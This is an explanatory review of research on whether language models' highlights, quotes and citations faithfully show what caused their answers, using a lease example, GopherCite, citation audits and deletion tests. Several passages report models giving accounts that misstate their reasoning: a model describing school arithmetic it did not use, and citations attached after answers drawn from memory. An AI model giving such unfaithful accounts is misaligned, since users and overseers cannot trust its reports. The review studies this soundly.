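# Can Language Models Be Trusted to Highlight the Text That Drove Their Answer?

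## What a highlight claims and how models produce one

In research on language models, a highlight is any marking of input text offered as the basis for an answer, such as a list of words, a copied sentence or a numbered citation. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing to continue a text. People use these models to ask questions about contracts, medical records and court filings that they have no time to reread. A highlight lets them check the answer against the source. It also appears to show where the answer came from, but a passage can confirm an answer that the model drew from somewhere else.

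Suppose a tenant pastes a six-sentence lease into a chat window. Sentences one and two set the rent and the deposit. Sentence three reads, "The landlord may enter the flat for repairs after giving 24 hours' notice." Sentence four forbids pets, sentence five lets either side end the lease with 60 days' notice, and sentence six divides the utility bills. The tenant asks how much warning the landlord must give before coming in. The model answers "24 hours" and highlights sentence three. The tenant then deletes sentence three, pastes the rest into a new chat and asks again. The model still answers "24 hours", because that figure appears in many leases and housing guides in its training data.

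Sentence three supports the answer, since anyone who reads it alone can confirm the 24 hours. Researchers often call this property citation correctness. The highlight is also plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person, and a housing adviser would have picked the same sentence. It is much less clear whether the highlight is faithful, meaning that it reports what influenced the model, because the model gave the same answer without that sentence.

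A highlight can also be faithful but useless as support. If the model had mistaken the 60 days in sentence five for the answer and highlighted that sentence, the highlight would accurately show the tenant where the wrong answer came from. In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) allow for this case but worry more about convincing explanations that hide the real cause. They cite user studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

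Readers will also assume that any text a highlight leaves unmarked counted for less. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) note in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that an explanation that repeats the whole input never omits an influential word but tells the reader nothing. Highlighting all six sentences of the lease would be just as uninformative.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) did much to establish the current use of the terms plausibility and faithfulness. It defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper imagines a system that marks random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations,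 even though the marks would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. So neither users' approval nor their improved performance is evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that an expert cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because somebody who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

### Four ways of making a highlight

The simplest way to get a highlight is to ask the model for one after it answers. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, had three small open models classify a text and then asked which words or phrases had mattered most. In their sample exchange, Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), labels a two-sentence film review negative and then gives the review's closing sentence, "Alas, these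 are only hints," as the most important phrase. Randl and colleagues call such a highlight an extractive self-explanation. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used a stricter criterion, asking for the words without which nobody could determine a paragraph's sentiment. Their prompt contains the paragraph but no earlier answer, so the model lists important words for a decision it has not yet written down.

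Inline citations usually appear as bracketed numbers after statements in the answer. They are common in retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, where a search program first fetches passages and adds them to the model's input along with the question. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to cite a document only for information that came from it, and to answer without a citation when the document was irrelevant. Such an instruction cannot guarantee that the citations are faithful. In some systems, the model writes an answer without citations, and a separate search then looks for passages to cite in support of it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call these citations unfaithful by design because the later search plays no part in producing the answer.

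A verbatim quote is a passage that the model copies from the document. A program can search the document for the copied string and mark it, as Randl and colleagues did with the phrases their models returned. A match proves that the words are in the document, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at its answer. If a phrase occurs more than once, a program that marks the first occurrence may mark the wrong one.

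Context attribution asks the model for nothing. An outside procedure gives every piece of the input a number that estimates its importance to the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reviews the main families:

- Deletion methods remove or mask a word and measure how far the output moves.
- Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the numbers that represent the word.
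- Surrogate methods, of which LIME is the best known, fit a simple model that imitates the large one in the neighbourhood of a single input.
- Shapley methods average a word's contribution over many combinations of the other words.
- Attention methods read off the weights with which the model combines information from different positions in the text.

These scores are better evidence of what caused the answer, because they come from the model's computation or from how its behaviour changes when its input changes, but they are still estimates. In a study of ChatGPT reviewed by Randl and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found that LIME, deletion and the model's own importance scores often differed on which words mattered. Scores for single words also miss relations between words. If the answer about the landlord depended on a match between "warning" in the question and "notice" in the lease,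 two separate scores would not show the match. Sun therefore also examines methods that score pairs of words or longer spans.

### A later highlight is a new prediction

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Randl and colleagues put the basic step in one line:

tₙ₊₁ = LLM(t₀, …, tₙ)

The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token in its vocabulary. A selection rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. In the tenant's chat, this produces "24" and then "hours". When the tenant asks which sentence mattered, the model generates its reply the same way, from the lease, the question, the answer and the new request.

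In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that an explanation given after an answer comes from another run of the model, which is optimised to satisfy the request and does not inspect the run that produced the answer. Sarkar calls such text "exoplanation" and holds that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt makes no essential difference.

The answer is also an input to the highlight. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a translation into French, in which the model's own words "Le chien est" help a great deal to predict "noir", although the English word "black" accounts for its meaning. It concludes that text already generated is a real cause of the next token, but that pointing to it answers a different question from how the prompt shaped the output. In the lease, only sentence three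 contains "24 hours". Once the answer includes those words, a model that only matched strings would highlight sentence three, wherever the answer had come from.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation it used. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do the addition by itself.

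Some of the earlier computation survives in the usual architecture. The program stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in the K/V cache, and later steps use them. This gives the model a route to information about its earlier processing, which Sarkar assumes it cannot reach. *Latent Introspection* (2026) gave a model under test a document containing this argument against the view that introspection is impossible in principle.

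Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models use this route. Lindsey inserted a pattern representing a concept into a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both released in 2025, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. In another test, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's response, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the activity preceding the word, the model accepted the word as intended. This is hard to explain unless the model consulted its earlier internal states. However, Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable, and detecting a strong artificial pattern falls far short of identifying which of six sentences affected an answer.

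*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds the wider evidence on such privileged access mixed. Anthropic has since reported that a small set of internal patterns in Claude plays a special role, and it compares these patterns to the brain activity that people can describe. If the comparison holds, a model might report some influences on its answer accurately and have no access to the rest.

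### Memory, documents and the faithful citation

The tenant's model could have taken "24 hours" from the lease or from what it learned in training. Researchers call what a model learned in training its parametric memory, because it is stored in the model's parameters. Retrieval supplies documents partly because this memory can be wrong or out of date, but a model can still use its memory when it has a document in its input.

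Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a model asked for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's night-life. The model may take "Berlin" from the first document and cite it. It may also produce "Berlin" from memory, then look for a document that agrees and cite the same one. The output is the same either way. Wallat and colleagues call the second process post-rationalization, and they later tested a commercial model for it with planted text. A model that post-rationalizes by matching only the word "Berlin" could even cite the night-life document. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) also describes a model writing an answer it already has and then attaching a passage that fits.

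Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited document was in the context the model received, supports the statement, and had a causal impact on it. This definition is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's because it requires support. The mistaken highlight of sentence five would meet Jacovi and Goldberg's definition but not this one. Wallat and colleagues think a model that answers from memory should either name itself as the source or omit the citation.

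Sentence three of the lease was in the context and supports the answer, so the remaining question is its causal impact. The tenant's deletion shows only that the model could do without the sentence. The model may still have copied "24 hours" from the lease in the first chat and relied on memory only in the second. Wallat and colleagues reasonably allow for this. They hold that if someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same statement another way, such as from other evidence or its memory. An unchanged answer therefore cannot by itself prove a citation unfaithful. A better experiment would change the lease to 48 hours. An answer of "48 hours" would show that the model used the sentence, at least in the edited lease, while "24 hours" would show that it relied on something else.

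A model could also be made to quote before it answers. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) separates two properties that the word "faithful" tends to cover. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects the decision-making process. It has causal faithfulness if the answer also depends on it, which is possible only if the explanation comes before the answer. The paper explains that a highlight produced after the answer can therefore never be causally faithful, although it may describe the decision accurately.

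Producing a highlight before the answer does not guarantee that the answer depends on it. A model could copy out sentence three and then give the answer it would have given anyway, and Siegel and colleagues expect this to become more common as models manage more tasks without written reasoning. Even if the answer does depend on the highlighted words, the model might use them in a way that a human reader does not understand.

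### Why every test is indirect

There is no record of the true cause of a model's answer. Anthropic says a model performs billions of computations for each word it writes, and none of them is labeled with the sentence of the prompt it drew on. Anthropic's 2025 tracing method captured only a fraction of this computation, even on short, simple prompts, and people needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words. Human annotators can't supply this record either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, they can mark only the text that ought to have mattered, which measures plausibility.

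van Dort and Heuss conclude that one has to look inside the model, since the same text can result from reading or from memory. Their own inspection suggests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides whether to cite largely by matching names between question and document. But internal evidence needs interpretation too. Siegel and colleagues recall a method that was meant to read from a model's activations whether it "knew" a statement to be untrue, and that later work found to pick up unrelated features in many cases. They expect that a robust verdict will take a combination of internal and external tests.

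Every available test is thus a proxy, as Sun stresses, and rests on assumptions that can fail. Erasure tests, for example, measure what happens when the highlighted text is removed (comprehensiveness) or when only that text is kept (sufficiency). According to Jacovi and Goldberg, such tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently. The lease example raises a similar problem, because the model could answer from either sentence three or its memory.

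Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models have still predicted a text's sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word was removed, that deleting a comma can change an output, and that the same prompt can give different outputs on different runs. They conclude that such tests are unsuitable for models' self-explanations, which seems too strong. Researchers can measure the noise with repeated runs and harmless control edits. And if a prediction stays the same after the words that supposedly drove it are removed, that is itself a sign, as they acknowledge, that the explanation was unfaithful.

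Jacovi and Goldberg draw a more practical lesson, which is to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. They argue that an explanation loses information because it is shorter than the process it describes, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the two differ. A model might highlight a lease quite faithfully when the notice period is an unusual 31 hours, which it could hardly have guessed, but much less faithfully when the period is the usual 24.

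## What matching quotes and checking support can show

A program that searches a document for a model's quotes can also reject the ones it does not find. Suppose the tenant's chat program asks the model to answer and then copy the exact words that support the answer. The program searches the lease for the quote, ignoring trivial differences such as line breaks and curly quotation marks. If it finds "after giving 24 hours' notice", it marks the place for the tenant. If the model instead returns "after giving 24 hours' written notice", the search fails because the lease does not contain the word "written". The program then rejects the quote and either asks again or withholds the answer.

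Searching the source for a quote catches invented text but not misleading selection. The sentence "The landlord may enter the flat for repairs" is also in the lease. A model that quoted only those words to support the answer "no notice is needed" would pass the search, and a tenant who saw only the quote might accept the answer. Somebody still has to compare the quote with the claim, preferably with enough of the surrounding text to notice what the model left out.

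### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system of this kind from DeepMind. The model has 280 billion parameters and answers questions from Google Search results or from a document the user provides. It writes the answer, the document's title and a quote as a single string, separated by special symbols. While the model writes the quote, the program can block every token that would depart from the source, so the quote always matches it. Even without this constraint, the model copied quotes perfectly about 75% of the time after a short round of training.

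Paid raters judged whether each answer was "plausible" and whether it was "supported". "Plausible" meant only that the answer was a reasonable, on-topic reply. "Supported" meant that the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. The raters also chose between pairs of answers, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The team then used the reward model to train GopherCite further and to pick the best of many candidate answers.

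The best versions of GopherCite gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that called for an explanation. When the system declined the 30% of questions whose answers had the lowest reward scores, these rates rose to about 90% and 80%. But a supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, raters found 59% of the answers plausible and supported but only 22% truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

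Menick and colleagues state that their method makes no attempt to guarantee faithfulness. The order in which GopherCite writes makes the reason clear:

P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c)

Here c stands for the documents in the model's input. The first factor is the probability of the answer, which does not depend on the quote. The second is the probability of the quote given the answer. The documents can influence the answer through c, but the model picks its quote afterwards, to suit that answer. The reward model also received only the question, the answer and the quote, so training could favour quotes that convinced people but could not favour quotes that reported what had influenced the answer. SelfCite, a later method, instead rewards a model for citing text whose deletion makes its answer less likely.

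### What a current product guarantees

Anthropic sells developers a citation feature for its Claude models. According to the feature's documentation, Anthropic's *Citations*, the system splits plain text and PDF files into sentences, and Claude can cite one sentence or several in a row. Claude writes each citation in an internal format, which a program uses to locate and extract the words. In the documentation's example, the source text is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When Claude answers that the grass is green, the citation contains the first sentence and its character positions, 0 to 20. Claude cannot misquote the document because the program copies the words directly from it. The smallest unit is normally a whole sentence, so Claude could not leave out the notice period when citing sentence three of the lease.

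The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Citations* states that citations "are guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". Anthropic's sample code also notes that the feature will not return citations to documents or locations that the developer did not supply. The guarantee does not cover whether the cited passage supports the claim or whether every claim has a citation. The current documentation advises developers who extract data fields to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the system guarantees neither.

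In its launch announcement, Anthropic (2025) went further and described citations as references to the passages that Claude "uses to generate responses". That is a causal claim, and a valid pointer to a passage does not show that Claude used the passage to generate its response.

### How researchers score support

To score support on a large scale, researchers divide an answer into separate statements and pair each one with the passage it cites. An entailment classifier, also known as a natural language inference (NLI) model, then predicts whether the statement follows from the passage. For example, the statement that the landlord must give 24 hours' notice before entering for repairs follows from sentence three of the lease, but the statement that the landlord must give the same notice before showing the flat to buyers does not.

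A model judge does the same job using a general-purpose language model with written instructions. The judge in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives a citation 1 if the source supports the facts in the statement, and 0 if the source contradicts or omits them or if the matter is uncertain.

Two common summary scores are citation precision and citation recall. Wallat and colleagues describe precision as the average correctness of the citations, and recall as the share of all statements that have an accurate citation. Suppose a model summarises the lease in five statements and gives four of them one citation each, and three of those citations are accurate. Precision is 3/4, or 75%, and recall is 3/5, or 60%. A model can raise its precision by citing sources only for statements that are easy to support, or raise its recall by adding more citations.

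Padding an answer with citations distorts both scores. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked how long a character named Gabby spends in a coma in *The Choice*. The model answers "three months" and attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", but none to "three months". All five citations may be correct, which would raise the average even though the one fact the reader asked for has no source. It is also unclear what claim a citation on the single word "novel" is meant to support.

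The judge also makes mistakes. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) found that GPT-4 agreed with doctors 88% of the time on whether a source supported a medical statement. If the doctors were always right and all of GPT-4's errors were in the same direction, a rate of unsupported statements measured with GPT-4 could be off by 12 percentage points.

### Audits of deployed systems

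That work was the preprint of SourceCheckup, an automated audit of medical citations that Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) later published in *Nature Communications* as *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. In the procedure in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, a model writes a question from a medical text, and the system under test answers in two or three sentences with web addresses as sources. A model then splits the answer into separate medical facts so that a judge can check each one.

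The published audit covered about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, according to Everything PR's *The Citation Accuracy Crisis*. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses lacked full support from the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses lacked full support. The rate for responses is higher because a response lacks full support if even one of its statements is unsupported.

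GPT-4o is now an old model, and *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang's audit of search products, dates from 2023. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 more recent models on 130 research questions. The models worked as research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with citations. For each of the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic. The share of citations that passed the fact check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

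When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score on the fact check fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed the drop.

Some of these failures may come from the scoring. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the citation may not have been intended to cover. Other scoring rules have produced much higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from a framework called FACT, in which citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.

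In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations that 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated, along with records of what each system had searched for and found. They also sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to models from the same four companies, including GPT-5.3-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then split the responses that involved a search into single claims and looked for support first in the citation next to each claim, then in the response's other citations, and finally in search results that the response did not cite.

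The adjacent citation supported 30% to 46% of claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support only in a search result that the response never cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in anything the system retrieved. The judges agreed with human annotators 93% of the time. However, each company's responses had a judge from the same company, which makes comparisons between companies less reliable.

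### From a true quote to a true cause

All these checks use only the source, the highlighted passage and the answer. As in the Berlin example, these can be identical whether the model read the answer or remembered it. When they are, the checks must give the same verdict in both cases, however good the judge is.

GopherCite's comparison tests show how easily a quote can support an answer it did not produce. In one test, Menick and colleagues took correct answers from an existing set of questions and paired each with the sentence in the Wikipedia article that best matched the words of the question and answer. Raters accepted 51% of these pairs as plausible and supported. In another, Gopher, the model on which GopherCite is based, answered questions without quoting anything. A program with no information about how Gopher had reached its answers then picked a passage from the search results that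 closely matched each answer's wording. Raters accepted 42% of these pairs, compared with 21% when Gopher wrote its own quotes.

Anthropic's guide for developers, *Reduce hallucinations*, suggests having Claude extract quotes from a long document before starting a task. It also suggests having Claude write a draft, look for a quote to support each claim, and remove any claim without one. The second method is a sensible way to remove unsupported claims, but Claude looks for each quote after writing the claim, so the quote isn't evidence of where the claim came from.

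*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of citation errors in research agents, describes a case in which an agent seems to have drawn on memory. The agent made several points that were missing from the notes it had received as input. Some of them did appear on the web page it cited, and the researchers take this as a sign that the model had prior knowledge of the subject. Anyone who checked those points against the page would have found support for them. This is a single case, and the researchers could detect it only because they had the agent's notes.

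For the same reason, some of Amani and colleagues' conclusions are too strong. They write that some claims "rely on" search results that the response did not cite. Their test shows that those results support the claims, but the model could have known the same facts from training. The study's accuracy scores suggest that this is a real possibility. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to search on 825 of the 1,000 prompts, and its answers to those prompts scored 3.29 out of 5 for factual accuracy with search and 3.41 with search switched off. The source of any particular claim cannot be traced from average scores, but this model evidently did not need the web for much of what it looked up. GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 140 prompts and did need the results, since its score on those prompts fell from 3.50 to 2.81 without search.

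A failed support check is no better as evidence of what caused the answer. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* also describes an agent that reported a billion-dollar investment in AI, said it equalled 0.5% of annual fee income, and cited a press release from the accounting firm PwC for both claims. The press release did not contain the percentage, but two other documents in the agent's input did, and the agent had not cited them. An auditor with only the press release would probably have concluded that the agent made up the figure.

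Support can be good evidence that a passage drove the answer when the model was unlikely to get the answer right without the document. Suppose a model would answer "24 hours" eight times in ten and "31 hours" once in a thousand if it ignored the lease, but would always give the lease's figure if it used the lease. If the lease says 24 hours, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the model used the lease by 1/0.8, or 1.25, which is hardly any evidence. If the lease says 31 hours, a correct answer multiplies those odds by 1,000. The support check gives the same result in both cases because it doesn't measure the chance of getting the answer right without the document. None of these audits estimated that chance for individual claims.

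### When support is enough

Many readers need a highlight only to point them to the right passage, and don't care how the model reached its answer. The tenant can read sentence three and see that the lease requires 24 hours' notice, whether the model got the answer from that sentence or from a housing guide in its training data. This covers a large share of everyday use, provided the reader opens the passage, understands it and can settle the question from it.

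A passage can support an answer without settling the question. Suppose one clause of a forty-page lease sets a notice period of 24 hours, and a later clause raises it to 48 hours for furnished flats. A model that answers "24 hours" from memory and then looks for support will find the first clause and may stop there. The tenant of a furnished flat then gets a wrong answer backed by an accurate quote. Menick and colleagues list such cherry-picking among the limits of their method and suggest a second agent that searches for quotes against the claim. Knowing that the model had answered from memory would give the tenant a reason to read the rest of the lease.

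Readers may also lack the knowledge to judge what they read. Wallat and colleagues point to legal and medical documents, where a simple fact check may miss a nuance. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists and supports the claim and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A study of the wrong age group, or one that later research has overturned, can fully support a sentence and still be a bad basis for treatment.

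The argument fails when people generalize from a few checks. A property manager might run a model over 500 leases, find that the highlight supports the answer in the first 20, and trust the rest without checking. If all 20 leases have the usual 24-hour notice period, they provide almost no evidence that the model reads the notice clause. The model might then answer 24 hours for a lease that says 48, and the manager wouldn't find out until the tenant complained. Checking support in all 500 leases would have caught the error.

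Sometimes people need to know why a model made its decision. If a model rejects a job application and highlights a missing certificate, a recruiter can confirm that the certificate is missing. But this doesn't show whether the missing certificate caused the rejection, which is what an applicant needs to know if they suspect the model reacted to their foreign-sounding name.

### What people do with the evidence

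The case for support assumes that people look at the evidence, but often they do not. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources, and about 7% did for some health questions. The paper's own experiment, which is also a chapter of Sun's thesis, put the evidence one click away, inside the task window.

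The 208 participants each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw a true-or-false verdict from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents they could open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and certainty. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

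| Explanation shown | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. However, people without an explanation were more likely to open every document. Only three participants opened none. Participants reported basing 68% of their decisions on the evidence, 52% on the explanation and 20% on their own knowledge.

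These results and the pilot sessions support the view that accessible evidence helps people a great deal. When Warren and colleagues asked the first few volunteers simply whether a claim was true and set no time limit, the volunteers often read the documents and ignored the model. The researchers then changed the question so that people would pay attention to the model's verdict. But every group in the main experiment had the evidence, so the study cannot show how much the evidence itself reduced reliance on wrong verdicts, and people still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. They also had only two documents per claim, which the instructions told them to regard as reasonably reliable.

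Participants who trusted the system more tended to use the explanations more (correlation 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). These small correlations suggest that people who trust the model more are somewhat less likely to check its answers.

Many participants also wanted to know whether the model had used the evidence. One reported considering "whether the AI's decision was based off the evidence", and another wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." The explanations were worded as though they could show this, since each began by presenting parts of the evidence as those "with the most impact" on the verdict. But the researchers made sure that every explanation opened with that phrase, and the model had been told only to explain the verdict by citing or summarising the evidence. The study did not test whether those parts had influenced the verdict.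 The participant who spotted errors had found flaws in the explanation, but a different process may have produced the verdict.

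## Deleting the words a model says mattered

The most direct way to find out whether highlighted text influenced an answer is to remove the text and ask again. The tenant tried this with sentence three of the lease, but could see only whether the answer changed. Researchers who can read a model's probabilities can detect smaller effects. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for testing highlights, defined the two measures that most later work has adopted:

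comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here x is the whole input, r is the highlighted text, and x \ r is the input without that text. The function m is the model's probability for the answer it gave on the whole input, even if deleting r changes its answer.

If the model needed the highlighted text, removing it should lower this probability a lot, so comprehensiveness should be high. Sufficiency should be close to zero if the highlighted text is enough to produce the answer, because the probability should stay about the same when the model is given only that text. Some later papers define sufficiency so that a high score is good. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model gave its answer a higher probability without the highlighted text.

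Suppose the model gives "24 hours" a probability of 0.99 with the full lease, 0.80 without sentence three, and 0.98 with sentence three alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19, and sufficiency is 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01. Now suppose the lease says 31 hours instead, and deleting sentence three lowers the probability of "31 hours" from 0.99 to 0.001. Comprehensiveness is about 0.99. The model may have read sentence three the same way both times, but its highlight scores lower on the ordinary 24-hour lease because the model could have guessed that figure without the sentence.

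Guessing can also make a bad highlight look sufficient. If the model had highlighted the ban on pets in the 24-hour lease, it might still give "24 hours" a probability of 0.80 when shown only that sentence. The sufficiency score would be 0.19, which looks respectable but is the same score the model would get with no lease at all.

DeYoung and colleagues therefore also reported scores for randomly chosen words. They used film reviews and a classifier built on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and averaged the scores over removals of 1% to 50% of the text. Comprehensiveness was 0.06 for random words, 0.13 for the words with the highest attention weights and 0.19 for the words LIME picked. The attention-based words agreed best with those that human annotators had marked, although LIME's words had more influence on the classifier.

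### When two sentences say the same thing

Suppose the 31-hour lease has a seventh sentence: "Repair workers must give the tenant 31 hours' warning before a visit." Suppose also that only this sentence and sentence three affect the model's answer. The log-odds of "31 hours" are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of that answer. They are −7 with neither sentence present, and each sentence adds 12.

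| Sentences the model sees | Log-odds of "31 hours" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −7 | 0.001 |
| Three only | 5 | 0.993 |
| Seven only | 5 | 0.993 |
| Both | 17 | 1.000 |

Deleting sentence three lowers the probability from 1.000 to 0.993, for a comprehensiveness score of 0.007. Deleting sentence seven instead gives the same score. These low scores suggest that neither sentence mattered, although the model used both equally. Deleting both gives a score of 0.999. The individual scores are low because a probability cannot exceed 1. Once one sentence has made the answer nearly certain, the other can add almost nothing.

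Sufficiency works better here. Sentence three alone keeps the probability at 0.993, which gives a nearly perfect score of 0.007. But low comprehensiveness with good sufficiency does not prove that the text is redundant, because the model's memory produced a similar pattern with the 24-hour lease. Deleting the whole lease separates the two cases. A model that still answers "24 hours" without it is relying on memory, while a model that can no longer answer "31 hours" must have taken the figure from somewhere in the document.

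A Shapley method would split the credit correctly. It would average what sentence three adds when it comes first (0.992) and when it comes second (0.007), and give each of the two sentences about 0.50. But an exact calculation requires testing every combination of sentences. Seven sentences have 128 combinations and forty have more than a trillion, so practical methods such as ContextCite test only a random sample.

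People leave out redundant evidence too. DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive markings for some of their datasets, noting that annotators often mark only enough text to justify a label. A model that highlights one of two equivalent sentences does much the same, and it would be harsh to call the highlight unfaithful for that reason alone.

### ChatGPT's scores for its own words

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind on a chatbot. They gave ChatGPT 100 sentences from film reviews and asked it whether each was positive or negative, how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 1, and how important each word had been. They had no access to the model's probabilities, so they used its stated confidence instead.

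When ChatGPT gave its verdict first, comprehensiveness was 0.27 for its own importance scores, 0.27 for LIME and 0.20 for occlusion, which deletes one word at a time. Removing the word each method ranked highest reversed the verdict in only 7% of cases for ChatGPT's scores, 10% for LIME and 14% for occlusion. The self-explanations therefore did about as well as LIME, which needed an average of 183 altered inputs and about 20 minutes per sentence.

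Redundancy could explain why the methods scored similarly even though they often picked different words. Huang and colleagues give more weight to the possibility that the test could not separate good explanations from bad ones. ChatGPT tended to state round numbers such as 0.8 or 0.9 and to repeat them after a deletion. Deleting a single word had no effect for 54.5% of words when ChatGPT gave its verdict first, and for 82.6% when it gave its explanation first.

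In one example, ChatGPT gave the sentence "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" a confidence of 0.90. The researchers removed "ever", "greatest", "family-oriented" and "fantasy-adventure" one after another, and ChatGPT still gave the remaining words, "One of the, movies.", a confidence of 0.80. The confidence fell to 0.50 only when they also removed "One". Huang and colleagues suggest that the model filled in the missing words or ignored the gaps as typing errors. That seems likely here, since a review that says "one of the … movies" usually praises the film.

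The importance scores were also suspect. When the researchers included worked examples with made-up scores, ChatGPT tended to give common words such as "the" the same scores as in the examples. A score copied from an example can't measure the word's effect on the new sentence.

### Letting the model answer "unknown"

Madsen and colleagues used what they call a self-consistency check, which does not rely on the model's stated confidence. The model listed the important words, and a program replaced each one in the text with a redaction marker. The model then classified the redacted text, with "unknown" as an option, in a new session that did not include its earlier answer. The explanation passed if the model could no longer classify the text.

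Madsen and colleagues tested Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral 7B on four tasks. Llama 2 70B listed words that passed reliably only when it was deciding whether one text follows from another or answering questions about very simple stories in which, as the researchers point out, only a person and a place matter. On film reviews, Mistral 7B did far better than any other model. When the models had to write out the redacted text themselves, Falcon 40B was generally the best. For counterfactual explanations, which edit the text to reverse the verdict, Llama 2 70B was faithful only on film reviews.

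Rewording the prompt made little difference to Llama 2 70B. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the type of explanation, and that people should not trust self-explanations in general. They dropped every example a model misclassified, which for some combinations was a large share of the data.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, offer another reason for such variation. Some models were so bad at a task that they gave nearly the same answer every time. On e-SNLI, a dataset in which the model must say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, Llama 2 7B answered "entailment" more than 80% of the time. Masking every word of the input never changed its answer, and masking only the highlighted words changed it in at most about 2% of cases, whichever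 method had chosen them. These rates are too low to show which highlights are better.

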